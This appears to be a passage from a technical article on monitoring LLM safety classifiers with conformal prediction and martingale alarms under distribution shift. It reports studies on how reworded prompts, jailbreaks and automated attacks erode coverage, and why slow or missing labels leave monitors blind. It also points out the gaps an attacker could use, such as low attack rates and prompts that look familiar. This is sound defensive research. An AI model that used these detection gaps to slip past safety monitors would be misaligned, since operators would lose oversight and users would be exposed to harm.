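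Attacks also usually make up only part of the traffic. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the monitor detected attacks at least 80% of the time only if they made up 20% or more of prompts. At 20%, the alarm came after about 365 prompts, including 73 attacks. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect attacks at 4% of traffic, after about 930 prompts, including 37 attacks. But its false-alarm rate on varied traffic is unclear. In one run it raised false alarms on practically every stream, and in another on 6.6% of them.

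The main monitor's false-alarm rate per stream of 500 prompts ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even 2% would mean about 40 false alarms a day. When Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and ordinary chats, DeBERTa's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using representative traffic to set the limit brought it down to 2.6%.

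### Adapting after the alarm

Leong also tested what the system could do after an alarm. The system returns a conformal set of labels for each prompt and abstains unless the set contains exactly one label, "harmful" or "harmless". After the alarm, it estimates likelihood ratios and uses them to reweight the calibration cases. The target coverage is 90%, meaning that 90% of sets should contain the true label. The table shows coverage after the shift, first without reweighting and then with it.

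| Classifier | Before the shift | Reworded | Public jailbreaks | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% → 37% | 79% → 81% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% → 19% | 54% → 56% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 69% → 76.5% | 47% → 53% |

These figures are upper limits on the violation rates. Leong labelled every prompt after the shift as harmful, so an error is a prediction set without the label "harmful". The system then abstains if the set is empty and answers the prompt otherwise. With Llama Guard, it may therefore have answered up to 82.5% of the reworded prompts before reweighting and up to 81% afterwards. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the model that reworded the prompts sometimes wrote a refusal instead, and these refusals were still labelled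 "harmful".

Reweighting did little for three of the four classifiers. To estimate the ratios, the method trains a small model to tell old prompts from new ones, using the thousands of numbers a large classifier uses to represent each prompt. With only a few hundred examples, the small model separated the two groups perfectly. It therefore gave every old prompt a ratio near 0, and a safeguard raised them all to the same minimum of 0.1. Equal weights change almost nothing, and they produce an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which an operator could mistake for a sign that old and new prompts match.

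Compressing each representation to 32 numbers fixed this on the public jailbreaks, raising coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat the test on the other shifts.

A deeper problem is that the calibration set contained only harmless prompts. Its scores show how well the classifier recognises harmless prompts, but no weighting of them can show how it rates harmful ones. A higher threshold can still raise coverage by putting both labels in more sets, but the system abstains in those cases. Leong didn't measure how often this happened, so DeBERTa's 98.5% on jailbreaks may have required many abstentions.

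### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Another defence is to refuse any input that looks unlike the calibration data. A conformal test does this with a p-value. It gives each input a score that is higher when the input looks less familiar, and compares a new input with n valid ones:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1)/(n + 1)

If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the input's score, p is 3/100. The test rejects the input when p is at most α. By the rank argument, it rejects a new valid input with probability at most α.

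In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) apply such a test to flow-based generators, which turn random noise into an output by moving it along a path. An ordinary flow-based generator produces a plausible output even for an impossible input. The researchers train theirs to follow nearly straight paths for valid inputs and crooked paths for invalid ones. The score is the distance between the path and a straight line with the same endpoints.

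The guarantee limits only how often the test rejects valid inputs. Random scores would satisfy it at α = 5% while missing 95% of unfamiliar inputs. With the ordinary generator, the test missed 97% to 98% of invalid inputs in a synthetic generation task, about as many as random scores would miss. With the new generator, it missed 4.6% in the same task and 1.0% in a synthetic prediction task. It also missed 1.6% of weather maps to which the researchers had added physically impossible hot spots.

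Those low miss rates were measured on particular invalid inputs, and the test can do worse on others. A generator trained on handwritten digits scored pictures of clothing higher than a valid digit 96% to 99% of the time, depending on the training method. It did the same for handwritten Japanese characters, which look more like digits, 86% to 89% of the time. An operator could bound the miss rate by calibrating on unfamiliar inputs, but would need a representative sample of inputs it hasn't seen yet. An attacker can also choose a prompt that looks familiar.

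### How a martingale accumulates evidence

A single small p-value is weak evidence, because one valid input in 20 has a p-value of 5% or less. A conformal martingale combines the p-values of many inputs by betting on them. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the following steps:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each case, use the earlier p-values to bet that the next one will be small, bet that it will be large, or hold some of the wealth back.
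3. Compute the new p-value. A bet on small values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 raises it by 40% and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a limit c.

If the cases are exchangeable and the test breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. As in the earlier betting tests, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches c to 1/c. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

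The wealth can grow only after unusual cases have arrived. Suppose one prompt in ten is an attack with a p-value near 0 and the others are ordinary. If the monitor always bets half of its wealth on small values, each attack raises the wealth by 25%, but the ordinary prompts slightly reduce it. The net growth is about 1.3% per prompt, so the wealth takes about 360 prompts to reach 100. By then about 36 attacks have arrived, and any that passed the filter may already have caused harm.

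In experiments on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, with a 1% limit on false alarms, the alarm came an average of 115 to 192 cases after a harmful change. A comparable test that tracked prediction errors directly took 475 to 813. If the pharmacy's violation rate jumped from 5% to 30% and the alarm came 115 questions later, the filter would have released about 35 wrong doses instead of the usual six.

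Prinster and colleagues also try to avoid alarms about harmless changes. If a hospital starts to see more young patients, an ordinary martingale may raise an alarm even though the model's predictions are as good as before. WATCH therefore runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When this second martingale grows, WATCH reweights the calibration cases by estimated likelihood ratios, and the main martingale then tests whether the reweighted cases match the new ones. On the medical data, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm after a change that had not pushed coverage below 90%, while WATCH adapted and raised no alarm.

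An alarm from the main martingale can mean that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, or that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct. If the second martingale raises no alarm, a change in the relationship is more likely. The main martingale needs the true outcome of every case, while the second needs only the inputs.

The 1/c bound applies only to false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real attack. Leong tried a martingale with the same settings on all four safety classifiers' scores. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams, far fewer than the main monitor. It detected every shift for the two smaller classifiers but only 57% to 77% of shifts for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose scores on harmless prompts vary more.

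### What drift-aware weights add

A system can adjust its threshold after every case, as adaptive conformal inference does, instead of waiting for an alarm. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) examines whether it helps to give more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. When the current prompt is unlike any past prompt, the method falls back on the most recent ones.

The threshold here is an upper limit on how risky the response will be. A violation is a response whose risk score exceeds that limit, and the target violation rate is 10%. If the limit is high, the system can abstain or ask for a review.

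Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run bound for adaptive conformal inference holds for any weights, even useless ones. It also holds for any sequence of scores, including one an attacker chose. The weights can therefore affect only how violations are spread over time and how high the limits have to be. The table shows average results on five kinds of simulated stream with abrupt changes.

| Method | Violations overall | Violations in the 150 steps after a change |
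|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 66.6% | 80.2% |
| Recent cases, no online update | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| Recent cases with online update | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 12.1% | 21.4% |
| DtACI, which combines several step sizes | 9.1% | 7.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the online update. After a change, the weighted method did slightly worse than the one that just used recent cases, though its limits were also slightly lower.

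The results on real outputs were similar. GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts, and a toxicity classifier measured the risk. After the type of prompt changed, the violation rate was 9.5% with PromptShift-CRC, 10.0% with a short window of recent cases and 9.3% with the longest window. On two question-answering benchmarks, the methods performed almost equally well because the model was often so wrong that every limit had to be close to the maximum. On one of them, MMLU, the system would have intervened on at least 99.9% of questions.

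The researchers then tried conditions that should favor the weights, by concentrating the weights on closer matches and by letting earlier types of prompt return. Neither change produced a consistent gain. The one practical advantage they found was that PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst window length, which helps an operator who doesn't know which length to choose.

They also tested whether a prompt's distance from past prompts warns of a violation. On MMLU, distance predicted violations barely better than chance, and on the toxicity data the most unusual prompts had fewer violations than the others. They attribute the weak results to the fact that prompts on the same topic can carry very different risks. This would be a particular problem with attacks, which the study did not include. If an attack resembles harmless prompts, those prompts get more weight and the limit is too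 low to trigger a review.

### Labels that arrive late or not at all

PromptShift-CRC receives each response's risk right after the decision. Leong points out that safety systems typically don't get labels in real time, so an operator may discover a failure only days or weeks later.

Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee when every label arrives d prompts late. The same cancellation argument applies, and the bound on the average error over T prompts grows by at most 2d/T. Up to d errors have no label yet, and the working level can overshoot by the equivalent of about d more errors before the labels reflect the stricter threshold. For a delay of 1,000 prompts, this adds up to 20 percentage points to the bound after 10,000 prompts and up to 0.2 points after a million.

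A bound on the long-run average gives little protection during an attack. A service with 1,000 prompts an hour and a one-day wait for labels handles 24,000 prompts before the first label from the attack arrives. If a tenth of them are attacks that pass the filter, the model receives 2,400 harmful prompts before the threshold adjusts. A martingale that needs labels can't start accumulating evidence until then either.

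Missing labels do more lasting damage. If the system counts unreported cases as safe, the true violation rate can stay above the target, just as it can when the pharmacists overlook wrong doses. Attackers who get a harmful answer have no reason to report it, so the share of violations that are reported probably falls when attacks increase.

Which prompts get labeled can also depend on the filter's decisions. If reviewers see only blocked prompts, they find no missed attacks, so the filter appears to catch every attack. If they see only released prompts, every harmful prompt in their sample is one the filter missed, so the sample doesn't represent harmful prompts as a whole.

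An operator can correct for this by reviewing random samples of blocked and released prompts and weighting the labels. If reviewers check every blocked prompt and 1% of released ones, each label on a released prompt counts 100 times. These weights are exact because the operator chose the sampling rates. But if 100 of 100,000 released prompts are attacks, a 1% sample contains one of them on average and may well contain none.
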